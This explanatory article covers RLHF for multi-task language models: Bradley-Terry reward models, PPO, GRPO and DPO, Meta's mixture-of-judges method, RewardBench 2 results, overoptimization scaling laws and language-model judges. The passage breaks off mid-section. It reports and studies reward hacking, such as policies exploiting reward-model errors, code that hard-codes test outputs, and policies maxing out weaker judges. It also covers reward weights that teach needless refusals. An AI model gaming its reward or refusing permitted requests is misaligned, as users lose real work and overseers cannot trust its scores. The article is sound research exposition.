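# Mixtures of judges and multiple reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback for multi-task language models

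## How a language model is trained against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare a language model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the rule that chooses the next action.

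The same language model usually has to chat, solve mathematics problems, write code and refuse dangerous requests. A single reward model works better for some of these tasks than for others, so developers combine several reward models or add other automatic checks. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, introduced one such combination, called a "mixture of judges". Each task has a set of pass/fail checks, and their combined results determine how an answer counts in training.

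### From raw text to a reward model

Training starts from a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama further, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

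OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for this further training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors as labellers and went through three steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning. Labellers wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them by ordinary next-token prediction. This took about 13,000 prompts.
- Reward modelling. Labellers ranked several answers that the models had written to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. This took 33,000 prompts.
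- Reinforcement learning. The policy answered 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all, and the reward model scored the results.

According to Lambert, each ranking covered four to nine answers, so one prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number. In this standard set-up no labeller ever supplies that number. Labellers only choose between answers, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects their choices to scores:

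P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The reward model gives scores r(a) and r(b) to two answers to the same prompt. It predicts the probability that a labeller would choose a by applying the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to the difference z = r(a) − r(b). The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability is about 73%. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores would give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the first example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose a and 1.31 if the labeller chose b, and the correction is also larger if the labeller chose b.

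The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, and adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Both answers in a pair also belong to the same prompt, so training never directly tests how scores compare across prompts. A 2 on a coding question need not mean the same quality as a 2 on a request for advice, or as a 2 from a different reward model. This matters a good deal when a developer wants to add scores together or set a threshold, but does no harm when one reward model ranks answers to one prompt.

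### Reinforcement learning on the score

In the last step, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make that answer more or less probable. Algorithms base this adjustment on the advantage, which is the score minus a baseline, because the score alone doesn't show whether the answer is better or worse than usual. If the baseline is the policy's usual score of 3 on a given prompt, an answer that scores 2 has an advantage of −1, and the update makes it less likely. An advantage further from zero produces a larger change.

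Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, takes its baseline from a value model. This is another network, typically a copy of a language model, that predicts at every token how much reward is still to come, so each token gets its own advantage. PPO commonly takes one to four update steps on each batch of answers and limits how far those steps can move the policy. It tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band (say 0.8 to 1.2) in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. PPO uses a lot of memory because it needs the policy, the reward model, the value model and usually a frozen copy of the starting model.

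Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, removes the value model. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and their mean score serves as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its score minus this mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four answers with scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If all the answers in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves some of the time, for instance between 20% and 80%. When each answer has several rewards, developers must also choose whether to normalise each reward or only their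 total.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and, in its standard form, trains the policy on stored pairs of answers rather than on new answers from the policy. It replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula with a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the starting model's. Lowering the loss raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. DPO is much simpler to run than PPO, but it has no separate reward score to which a developer could add a second measure, so any further standard must be applied earlier, when someone decides which answer in a pair is better.

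All of these methods commonly include a restraint on how far the policy may drift from its starting point. The usual form is a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The training objective becomes:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Suppose the policy gives an answer 20 times the probability that the starting model gave it. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.3. The KL divergence is the average of such log ratios over the policy's own answers. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. PPO implementations traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward, GRPO puts it in the loss, and DPO has it built in through β. Constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), the method in which Xu and colleagues use their judges,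 instead sets an upper limit on the divergence, which can vary by task.

The restraint is justified because most of the comparisons used to train the InstructGPT reward model were of answers from supervised models, before any reinforcement learning. The further a policy moves from answers of that kind, the less evidence there is to support the reward model's scores.

### Reward hacking

A policy hacks its reward when it gains a higher score by exploiting errors in the measure, without improving its answers. Suppose a reward model has learned from human choices to favour mathematics solutions with tidy steps and a confident final line, but cannot reliably tell a correct result from a wrong one. A neat wrong solution may then outscore a messy correct one. Because reinforcement learning uses only the score, it will push the policy towards neatness. The average reward will rise, while the share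 of correct answers may stay flat or fall. Xu and colleagues say they added a separate check on correctness partly because incorrect solutions can receive high rewards.

A KL penalty slows this process but does not remove its cause, as Xu and colleagues also point out. The penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, but it does not correct the reward model's mistakes. It penalizes a small move in a bad direction no more than an equally small move in a good one.

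### One policy, many standards

In multi-task training, a single set of weights learns from many kinds of prompts. InstructGPT was already a multi-task model. Among the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues gathered for their reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for brainstorming and 8.4% were chat, with smaller shares for rewriting, summarising, classifying and extracting information. One reward model scored them all, even though a request for a short story about a bear at the beach has no correct answer and a request to extract the names from a document more or less has one.

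Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, an update that improves its responses to one kind of prompt can worsen its responses to another. Ouyang and colleagues found a version of this when, after reinforcement learning, their model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced these declines, without lowering the labellers' ratings, by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text.

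The range of tasks has since widened. The Meta experiment covered general chat, precise instruction-following, mathematics and coding, engagement with the user, and safety. Each has a different standard for a good answer. A known solution can show whether a sum is right, and unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and check its output) can largely show whether code works. Chat responses are judged mainly by people's preferences. A refusal is a good response to a request for help with a weapon but a bad one to a request for a recipe.

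### Ensembles, specialised reward models and judges

"Using several reward models" can refer to three arrangements. Each addresses a different problem, so evidence that one works is only weak evidence that the others do.

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same quality. If three such models score an answer 2.4, 1.1 and 1.3, the average is 1.6, so the one unusually high score has less effect than it would alone. Averaging helps to the extent that the models err on different answers. If they all overrate the same answer, which is a shared error, the average overrates it too.

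Specialised reward models score different qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, or different tasks, such as chat and code. Two of them can disagree without either being wrong, because an answer can be both helpful and dangerous. Averaging the helpfulness and safety scores therefore determines how much extra helpfulness makes up for a given loss of safety, as well as smoothing out noise. According to Xu and colleagues, multi-task RLHF before their work typically used a weighted sum of this kind. A developer can also keep the scores separate and choose one reward model for each prompt, which is called routing.

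From here on, a judge means an automatic check that returns a verdict on an answer, in the simplest case pass or fail. It may be a program that compares a final result with the known solution, a trained classifier, or a language model prompted to check whether the answer meets some requirement. A pass/fail judge cannot rank two passing answers, so it is often used alongside a reward model. In CGPO, an answer that fails any judge counts as a violation, however high its reward. The method combines judges with specialised reward models and does not need an ensemble for either.

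### Rewards from verifiable answers

Learned rewards now play a much smaller role in training on mathematics and code. In "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", the policy attempts problems with checkable answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Lambert dates the term to the Tülu 3 project in the autumn of 2024, which used the method as a small final stage on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek then made it the main part of the training recipe for its R1 model, released in January 2025. Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones, and many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty from these runs to let the policy explore further.

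This has narrowed the problem of combining rewards but not removed it. R1's last training stage mixed verifiable rewards for reasoning with preference reward models for general requests, since chat has no answer key. Several 2026 recipes train a specialist model for each domain and then merge their skills into one model, so the combination happens later in the process. Checking can also be hard when the answer is known. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found rule-based checkers fragile when the answer was a matrix or a piecewise function. They trained a language model to compare answers and supply the reward, and report that it outperformed both conventional reward models and rule-based checkers, on problems with known solutions and on instruction-following tasks without them. One scorer may therefore cover more kinds of task than before,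 but it still has to apply different standards to different tasks, such as a proof and a letter of condolence.

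## Why one reward model fails across different tasks

A single reward model that scores chat, maths, code and safety has four problems. It judges some kinds of answer more accurately than others. Its scores are not comparable across prompts. The tasks can require opposite behaviour. Further training eventually starts to make answers worse, and when this happens depends on the reward model and its data, so it is unlikely to be at the same point for every task.

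Better data and larger models can make a reward model's accuracy more even across tasks. They help much less with conflicting goals, because even a perfect measure of helpfulness would give a high score to clear instructions for making a weapon.

### Accuracy by domain

The most direct evidence comes from testing reward models on their own, before anyone trains a policy against them. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, assembled 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests from real users. For most prompts the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so guessing would give 25%. The prompts fall into six domains:

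- Factuality (475 prompts): one accurate answer and three with factual errors.
- Precise instruction-following (160): one answer that obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u, and three that break it.
- Maths (183): one correct solution and three incorrect ones.
- Safety (450): one answer that declines the request and three that comply.
- Focus (495): one answer to the question asked and three that miss the point of it.
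- Ties (102): questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should put every right answer above every wrong one, without a strong preference among the right ones.

The table gives the percentage scores of five leading models. The two Skywork models are conventional reward models that output a number. LMUnit (from Contextual AI), Gemini and Claude are language models used as judges.

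| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5 72B) | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
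| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Gemma 2 27B) | 76.7 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 96.9 | 91.7 | 81.8 | 75.3 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 has the highest average score, but the runner-up, LMUnit, beats it on factuality by 87.2 to 84.6. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, cite this case as evidence that no single reward model is best for everything, and propose choosing one for each prompt. This case alone is weak evidence, because a gap of 2.6 points on 475 prompts is about 12 answers, which could be chance, and two language models produced the accuracy labels, which people only spot-checked.

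Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better example because it beats Skywork-Reward-V2 by 12 points on maths and trails it by 18 on focus, gaps that are unlikely to be chance. Five of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list hold the top score in at least one of the six domains. Precise instruction-following is hard for all 21. The best score is 66.3%, even though a short program can check the constraints exactly.

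These scores date from mid-2025, and newer models may well do better. The benchmark was still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested language-model judges on five of its six domains.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models to see where the differences come from, varying the base model and using two collections of preference data. Skywork's collection helped most with focus and safety, while the Allen Institute's Tülu collection was better for factuality. For maths, the base model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at maths, outperformed reward models ten times larger built on Llama and Tülu models. A reward model therefore seems to get much of its competence from its base model, and a developer who picks a base model for its maths may get a reward model that is worse at judging something else.

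It is less clear how much these gaps matter once training starts. Malik and colleagues first tried best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to every prompt in seven public tests. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the results.

The link between benchmark score and policy quality was much weaker in PPO training. The experiment used 17 different reward models to train the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, roughly matching the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had learned from a different mix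 of prompts, even with reward models near the top of the benchmark. These results suggest that a few extra benchmark points are a weak reason to switch reward models, but they do not show that uneven accuracy is harmless, because an average over nine tasks can hide a loss on one of them.

### Three scored pairs from Meta

Xu and colleagues show three pairs of answers in which their own reward models gave the higher score to the answer labelled worse. The maths pair asked for a simplification of 9 × 12/7 × (−35/36), which equals −15. A solution that lost the minus sign and ended at 15 scored 4.75, while the correct solution scored 4.59. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference of 0.16 means that the reward model predicted about a 54% chance that the wrong solution would be preferred. The two solutions cancel common factors in much the same way and differ in little except the sign.

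The coding pair is less convincing because the program labelled better is wrong. The task was to write a function that decides whether a number is a perfect cube. The program labelled worse looks the number up in a hard-coded list of cubes, and it scored 1.8. The program labelled better scored 0.96. It cubes the number's integer square root and checks whether the result equals the number, when it should have used the cube root. For example, it rejects 27, because the integer square root of 27 is 5, and 5 cubed is 125. The only numbers it accepts are 0, 1 and 8.

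The lookup table is wrong too. It has 2163 instead of 2197, and a stray word in the printed version would stop the program from running. Neither program works, so the label "high quality" is doubtful, and the pair does not show a reward model ranking a bad program above a good one. The pair is better evidence for unit tests, because a single test with the number 27 would have shown that the program the paper labels as good fails.

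All three pairs are illustrations chosen by Xu and colleagues, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

### Scores from different prompts

The same figures show the problem with comparing scores across prompts. Meta used one helpfulness reward model for both maths and code. Both maths solutions, including the wrong one, scored at least 2.79 points more than either program. A developer who kept only answers that scored above 3 would keep the wrong maths solution and discard both programs, as well as any correct program that scored 2.

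Training compares only answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can add a different constant to its scores for each prompt and still fit the labellers' choices equally well. For example, it could add 4 to the score of every answer to an arithmetic problem and 1 to the score of every answer to a coding exercise.

The effect on reinforcement learning depends on the baseline. If a batch contains only the four answers above and the algorithm subtracts their overall average of about 3.0, the wrong maths solution gets an advantage of +1.7 and the right one +1.6, while the programs get −1.2 and −2.1. The update would make both maths solutions more likely and both programs less likely. Over many samples such an offset cancels, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. With only a few answers per prompt, it adds noise to every update.

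GRPO removes the offset by subtracting each prompt's average reward. The maths solutions then score +0.08 and −0.08, and the programs +0.42 and −0.42. However, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which turns both pairs into +1 and −1. The reward model scored the wrong maths solution only slightly higher than the right one, but that small gap now moves the policy as much as the larger gap between the programs.

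Without that division, prompts whose scores range over five points will move the policy more than prompts whose scores range over half a point, even if the quality of the answers varies just as much. Xu and colleagues warn that PPO can perform poorly for this reason. CGPO replaces the raw score with the estimated probability that an answer beats a baseline answer to the same prompt. Separately, some tasks can move the policy more than others.

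### Conflicting goals

Combining reward models can fail even when every score is accurate and on the same scale from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues mention a mixture with 90% of the weight on helpfulness and 10% on harmlessness, which may work well on safe prompts but lead to risky answers on dangerous ones. They give no scores, but hypothetical ones show how this happens. If a user asks for something dangerous, complying might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.0 for harmlessness, while refusing scores 0.1 and 1.0. The weighted total is then 0.90 for complying and 0.19 for refusing, so the combined reward favors complying.

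Complying: 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 0.90

Refusing: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.19

Training on this total teaches the policy to comply, although neither reward model has made a mistake.

Changing the weights only partly solves the problem. In this example, refusing scores higher than complying once the weight on helpfulness drops below about 53%. But with equal weights it leads by only 0.55 to 0.50, so a small scoring error is enough to reverse the result. If the harmlessness model scored the dangerous answer 0.2 instead of 0, complying would lead by 0.60 to 0.55.

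A weight of 80% on harmlessness gives a comfortable margin on the dangerous request, but it can make the policy refuse harmless ones. Xu and colleagues test for needless refusals with prompts such as "How to kill the lights". Suppose the harmlessness model scores a useful answer to this prompt at only 0.7 because of the word "kill", and the other scores are unchanged. The useful answer then totals 0.76 and a refusal 0.82, so the policy learns to refuse. Equal weights rank the responses to both prompts correctly, but the margin on the dangerous one is thin.

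A single reward model can weight goals differently for different prompts, because it takes both the prompt and the answer as input. In principle it can learn to score refusals highly when a request is dangerous and poorly when it is not. Xu and colleagues likewise accept that a large enough language model could maximize both helpfulness and safety, but they object to applying the same mixture of rewards to every prompt.

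Each safety item in RewardBench 2 sets one correct refusal against three answers that comply. A reward model that favoured refusals everywhere would therefore do well, so safety scores as high as 96.9% don't show that reward models have learned when to refuse and when to comply.

The labels also have to be consistent, which can be hard, as the last of Meta's three pairs shows. The prompt asked what things people are unaware of that could kill them instantly. The reward model gave 0.37 to an answer that went straight to examples and −0.44 to one that opened with a paragraph about caution, but Xu and colleagues labelled the second answer the better one. Many users would disagree, and a labeller thinking about helpfulness might well have preferred the first answer too. Whether the reward model made an error depends on the developer's policy.

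### Different stopping points

A policy that trains for too long against a flawed reward model gets worse, even as its score from that model keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by replacing human labellers with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score counted as the true quality of an answer. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimised against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

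They described the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where α sets the rate of the early gains and β sets how quickly the gains run out. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), after which more training lowers the true score.

The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. Suppose two reward models both have α = 1. With β at 0.5, the true score peaks at 1.36, when the KL divergence is about 7. With β at 0.4, it peaks at 1.79, when the divergence is about 20. If the developer stops both runs at the earlier peak, the true score for the model with the lower β is only 1.63. If both runs continue to the later peak, the score for the other model falls back to 1.12. When one policy learns from both models at once, any shared limit on the divergence keeps at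 least one of the true scores below its peak.

In the experiments, β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, while α for reinforcement learning stayed almost constant. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size had little effect on where the gold score peaked, and policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached the peak at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, using one penalty for all tasks amounts to choosing one stopping point for all of them.

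Random error in the scores explains only part of the pattern. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in the proxy score is real and half comes from selecting answers that happened to be scored too high. Such error slows the improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues point out that the later decline therefore needs another explanation, such as errors with a different distribution or answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

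The same problem appears in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure true quality and found that Gao's formula fitted the results of DPO-type methods well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues varied the size and data of their reward models but did not compare tasks. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, came closer by studying rewards that combine several component models. Each component has a threshold past which a higher score no longer means a better answer. They found that correlation between the components significantly affects where these thresholds lie, so a threshold found for one component in isolation may not hold once the rewards are combined.

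Moskovitz and colleagues give each reward a target instead of maximising it without limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a simplified version with one learned reward model. Trial runs first maximise the reward with no KL penalty, and a plot of the scores against a gold model's shows where the true score peaks, which sets the target. The main run then keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting model while requiring the reward to reach that target. In the original method, the weights on the component rewards adjust during training to keep each reward within its useful range. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a way to search for the thresholds within a single run. Xu and colleagues cite this work when they argue that a uniform stopping point is impractical for multi-task training.

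More recent work ties the safe amount of training to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to train proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gain in true score was roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks doing harm, so the limit should grow with the logarithm of the data. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

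The allowance for divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles it and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. Meta's data included 11,668 pairs for instruction following and 244,232 for safety. If nothing else differed, the formula would allow about a third more divergence for safety.

The theory of Aouad and colleagues also includes a term for how far comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, and this transfer probably varies between tasks. Their prompts mixed code, maths and other topics, and they did not fit a separate curve for each topic. The evidence that reward models peak at different points is strong, but applying it to different tasks is still an inference.

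### The case for one general evaluator

Some of these difficulties are reasons to share a reward model between tasks. If the tasks are related, data for one can improve the scoring of another, and separate reward models each have less training data. Xu and colleagues used one helpfulness model for chat, instruction-following, maths and code because they had seen a positive correlation among these tasks, and they expected it to outperform separate models trained on each. They kept separate reward models for safety and user engagement, so the helpfulness model's scores did not need to reflect a trade-off between usefulness and safety.

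Malik and colleagues provide some experimental support. For every base model they tried, reward models trained on both of their preference collections had a higher average score than those trained on either one alone. The collections had different strengths, and combining them evidently did not cancel those strengths out. However, the base model still had a large effect on maths even with the added data. Xu and colleagues still added programs to check the answers, although Meta's shared model had plenty of maths and code data.

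The more ambitious proposal replaces the scoring model with a language model that reasons before giving a verdict. Aggarwal and colleagues call their version RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. They first train the evaluator on problems with known solutions, rewarding it for correct verdicts. The evaluator then compares several of the policy's answers to the same prompt, and its comparisons serve as the rewards. They argue that a conventional reward model produces a number without reasoning about the answer, which makes it easier to exploit and less useful on complex reasoning.

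An evaluator trained on the policy's own answers outperformed conventional reward models, rule-based checkers, and language models that were only prompted for verdicts, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

A reasoning model can be useful for checking answers even when the right answer is known. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which OpenAI's o3 and a rule-based program disagreed about whether a mathematical answer matched the reference, and had people label them. o3 was right in 94% of them. The sample contains only disagreements, so it doesn't capture errors that both made. Comparing an answer with a reference is also easier than judging one without a reference.

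An evaluator of this kind avoids some of the problems with scores because it compares answers to the same prompt and does not need a common scale. It may also narrow the gaps between domains, although a general reasoning model can still be very uneven. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on maths but was well behind on focus. The evaluator's verdict is also imperfect, and a policy can learn to exploit it. Aggarwal and colleagues' main comparisons cover maths, physics and instruction-following but not refusing dangerous requests, so they do not show whether one evaluator can handle the conflict between helpfulness and safety.

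## What the judges are and how far they can be trusted in training

Programs can reliably judge narrow questions, such as whether a final result matches the known one. Language models can check far more, but a policy that trains against one for long enough tends to find answers the judge wrongly accepts. In experiments from 2026, stronger judges reduced this problem but did not remove it.

Meta's CGPO experiment used programs, trained classifiers and a prompted language model. Xu and colleagues describe five judges:

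| Judge | What it is | What it receives | An answer fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and code | Program | The answer, plus the known result or a set of unit tests | The result differs or a test fails |
| Precise instructions | Program | The answer and a list of format rules | It breaks any rule |
| False refusal | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned to detect refusals | The answer alone | It is a refusal |
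| Safety | Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier built on Llama 3 8B | Safety guidelines and the conversation | It contains unsafe content |
| Factuality | Llama 3 70B Instruct, prompted | The question, a reference answer and the policy's answer | It lacks the fact in the reference |

Each task has its own selection of judges. The factuality judge ran only on two sets of trivia and science questions with reference answers, so most chat answers had no fact check. Xu and colleagues give no error rates for the judges, but some likely mistakes follow from how each one works.

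### Programs

Every maths prompt includes an instruction to finish with the words "The final answer is" and the result. The program extracts the result from the last sentence and compares it with the stored one. A correct answer presented in any other way fails. Xu and colleagues accept these wrongful failures because penalising departures from the format should teach the policy to follow instructions.

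The program can also pass a solution it should fail. It doesn't check the working, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct.

For code, the program extracts the code block from the answer and runs it on the stored unit tests. As with maths, correct code in the wrong format fails. In one sample exercise, the model must write a function that finds the elements two lists have in common, and there are three tests. A function that simply returned the expected outputs for those three inputs would pass, although it would be useless on any other lists. More tests, or tests on random inputs, would make it harder to pass this way.

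The instruction judge uses string matching. The training prompts cover 23 kinds of rule, such as writing without commas, using only capital letters or putting the whole answer in JSON, a standard data format. Llama 3 70B wrote these prompts by combining a topic with up to three rules. The rules are stored with each prompt, so the judge does not have to infer them. It can check that an essay on public health has no commas, but it cannot assess the essay's quality.

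Passing a bad answer generally harms training more than failing a good one, because the bad answer earns a reward and reinforcement learning then makes answers like it more common. When a judge fails a good answer, that answer is wasted, but the policy can often avoid the next wrong failure by fixing its format.

### Classifiers and prompted language models

The false-refusal judge receives only the policy's answer, so it can detect a refusal but not whether it was needless. Xu and colleagues require the policy to respond when a chat prompt is free of harmful intent, so the check depends on sorting the prompts correctly beforehand. If a dangerous request ended up among the harmless ones, the judge would fail the policy for refusing it.

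The safety judge is given the conversation and a list of unsafe categories, and must begin its reply with "safe" or "unsafe". Meta added it because the safety reward model was not accurate enough alone.

The factuality judge is a general-purpose model with no special training for the job. It is prompted with a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and must decide whether the policy's answer contains the factual information in the reference. In one example, the question is who was president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared, and the reference answer is Harry S. Truman. As the prompt is worded, an answer that named Truman but got the year wrong would pass. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues describe this judge as looking for claims that contradict verified facts, which is a stricter test than the one in the prompt.

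All three of these judges are language models. A language model normally picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, but Meta's system compares the probabilities of the two possible verdicts and takes the more probable one. Suppose the factuality judge gives TRUE a probability of 60% and FALSE 40% for an answer. Meta's system would always pass that answer. If the verdict were picked at random, the answer would pass six times in ten, and two identical answers in one batch could get opposite verdicts.

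This removes the randomness but leaves any bias in place. A judge that slightly favors the wrong verdict on some type of answer will now give that verdict every time. The comparison also discards the judge's confidence, since 51% and 99% both count as a pass. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps that information. Its judges score answers from 0 to 9, and the reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge puts 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on 8, the reward is 7.4.

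A language-model judge can err by choosing the wrong criteria or by applying the right ones carelessly, according to Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*. In maths and code, the main criterion is obviously correctness, so careless application is the bigger risk. In chat, the verdict may depend on whether the judge gives more weight to detail or brevity.

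The usual way to train a judge is to reward it when its final verdict matches a human label. Hong and colleagues argue that this works well for maths and code but gives little guidance on which criteria to use for chat. They trained judges on the annotators' short written reasons instead, and gained 2 to 9 percentage points on the subjective categories they tested.

Judges that compare two answers can also favour an answer for its position or length. To counter this, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, had GPT-4o judge every pair in both orders. For the first stage of training, they kept only the cases where it chose the right answer both times, and they balanced the data so that the better answer was as likely to be the shorter one as the longer one. After a second stage on harder pairs, their 32-billion-parameter judge scored 92.7% on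 RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, compared with 87.0% for Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, which did not have this training. Meta's judges look at one answer at a time, so position bias does not affect them.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. A language model judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Because the criteria are fixed in advance, the judge only has to apply them.

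Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula in which some criteria describe things the answer should have and others describe faults:

reward = (weight of desired criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

Unlike CGPO's judges, a rubric can give partial credit. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for naming two common causes and 2 for not recommending a prescription drug. An answer that advises urgent care, names only one cause and recommends no prescription drug scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

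Several groups began using rubric scores as rewards in 2025, in papers such as *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. The method extends reinforcement learning to tasks without an answer key, such as medical advice. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Dropout* that recent work reports strong gains from the method, but their experiments and those of Mahmoud and colleagues show that these gains can be misleading.

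### Training against a stronger judge's imitators

Liu and colleagues at Yale and Meta ran the most detailed test of language-model judges in training. They borrowed the design that Gao and colleagues used for reward models, in which one strong model's scores are treated as correct. Their "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers to varied prompts from the Tülu 3 project, and the team used these roughly 164,000 scores to train smaller judges built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

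The smaller judges were of two kinds:

- Non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately.
- Reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first. They learned to imitate the gold judge's own reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward that was higher the closer their score came to the gold judge's.

Liu and colleagues then used each judge to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The starting models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. They did not use the gold judge to train these policies, but used it during training to score the policies' answers to 1,000 separate prompts.

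Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

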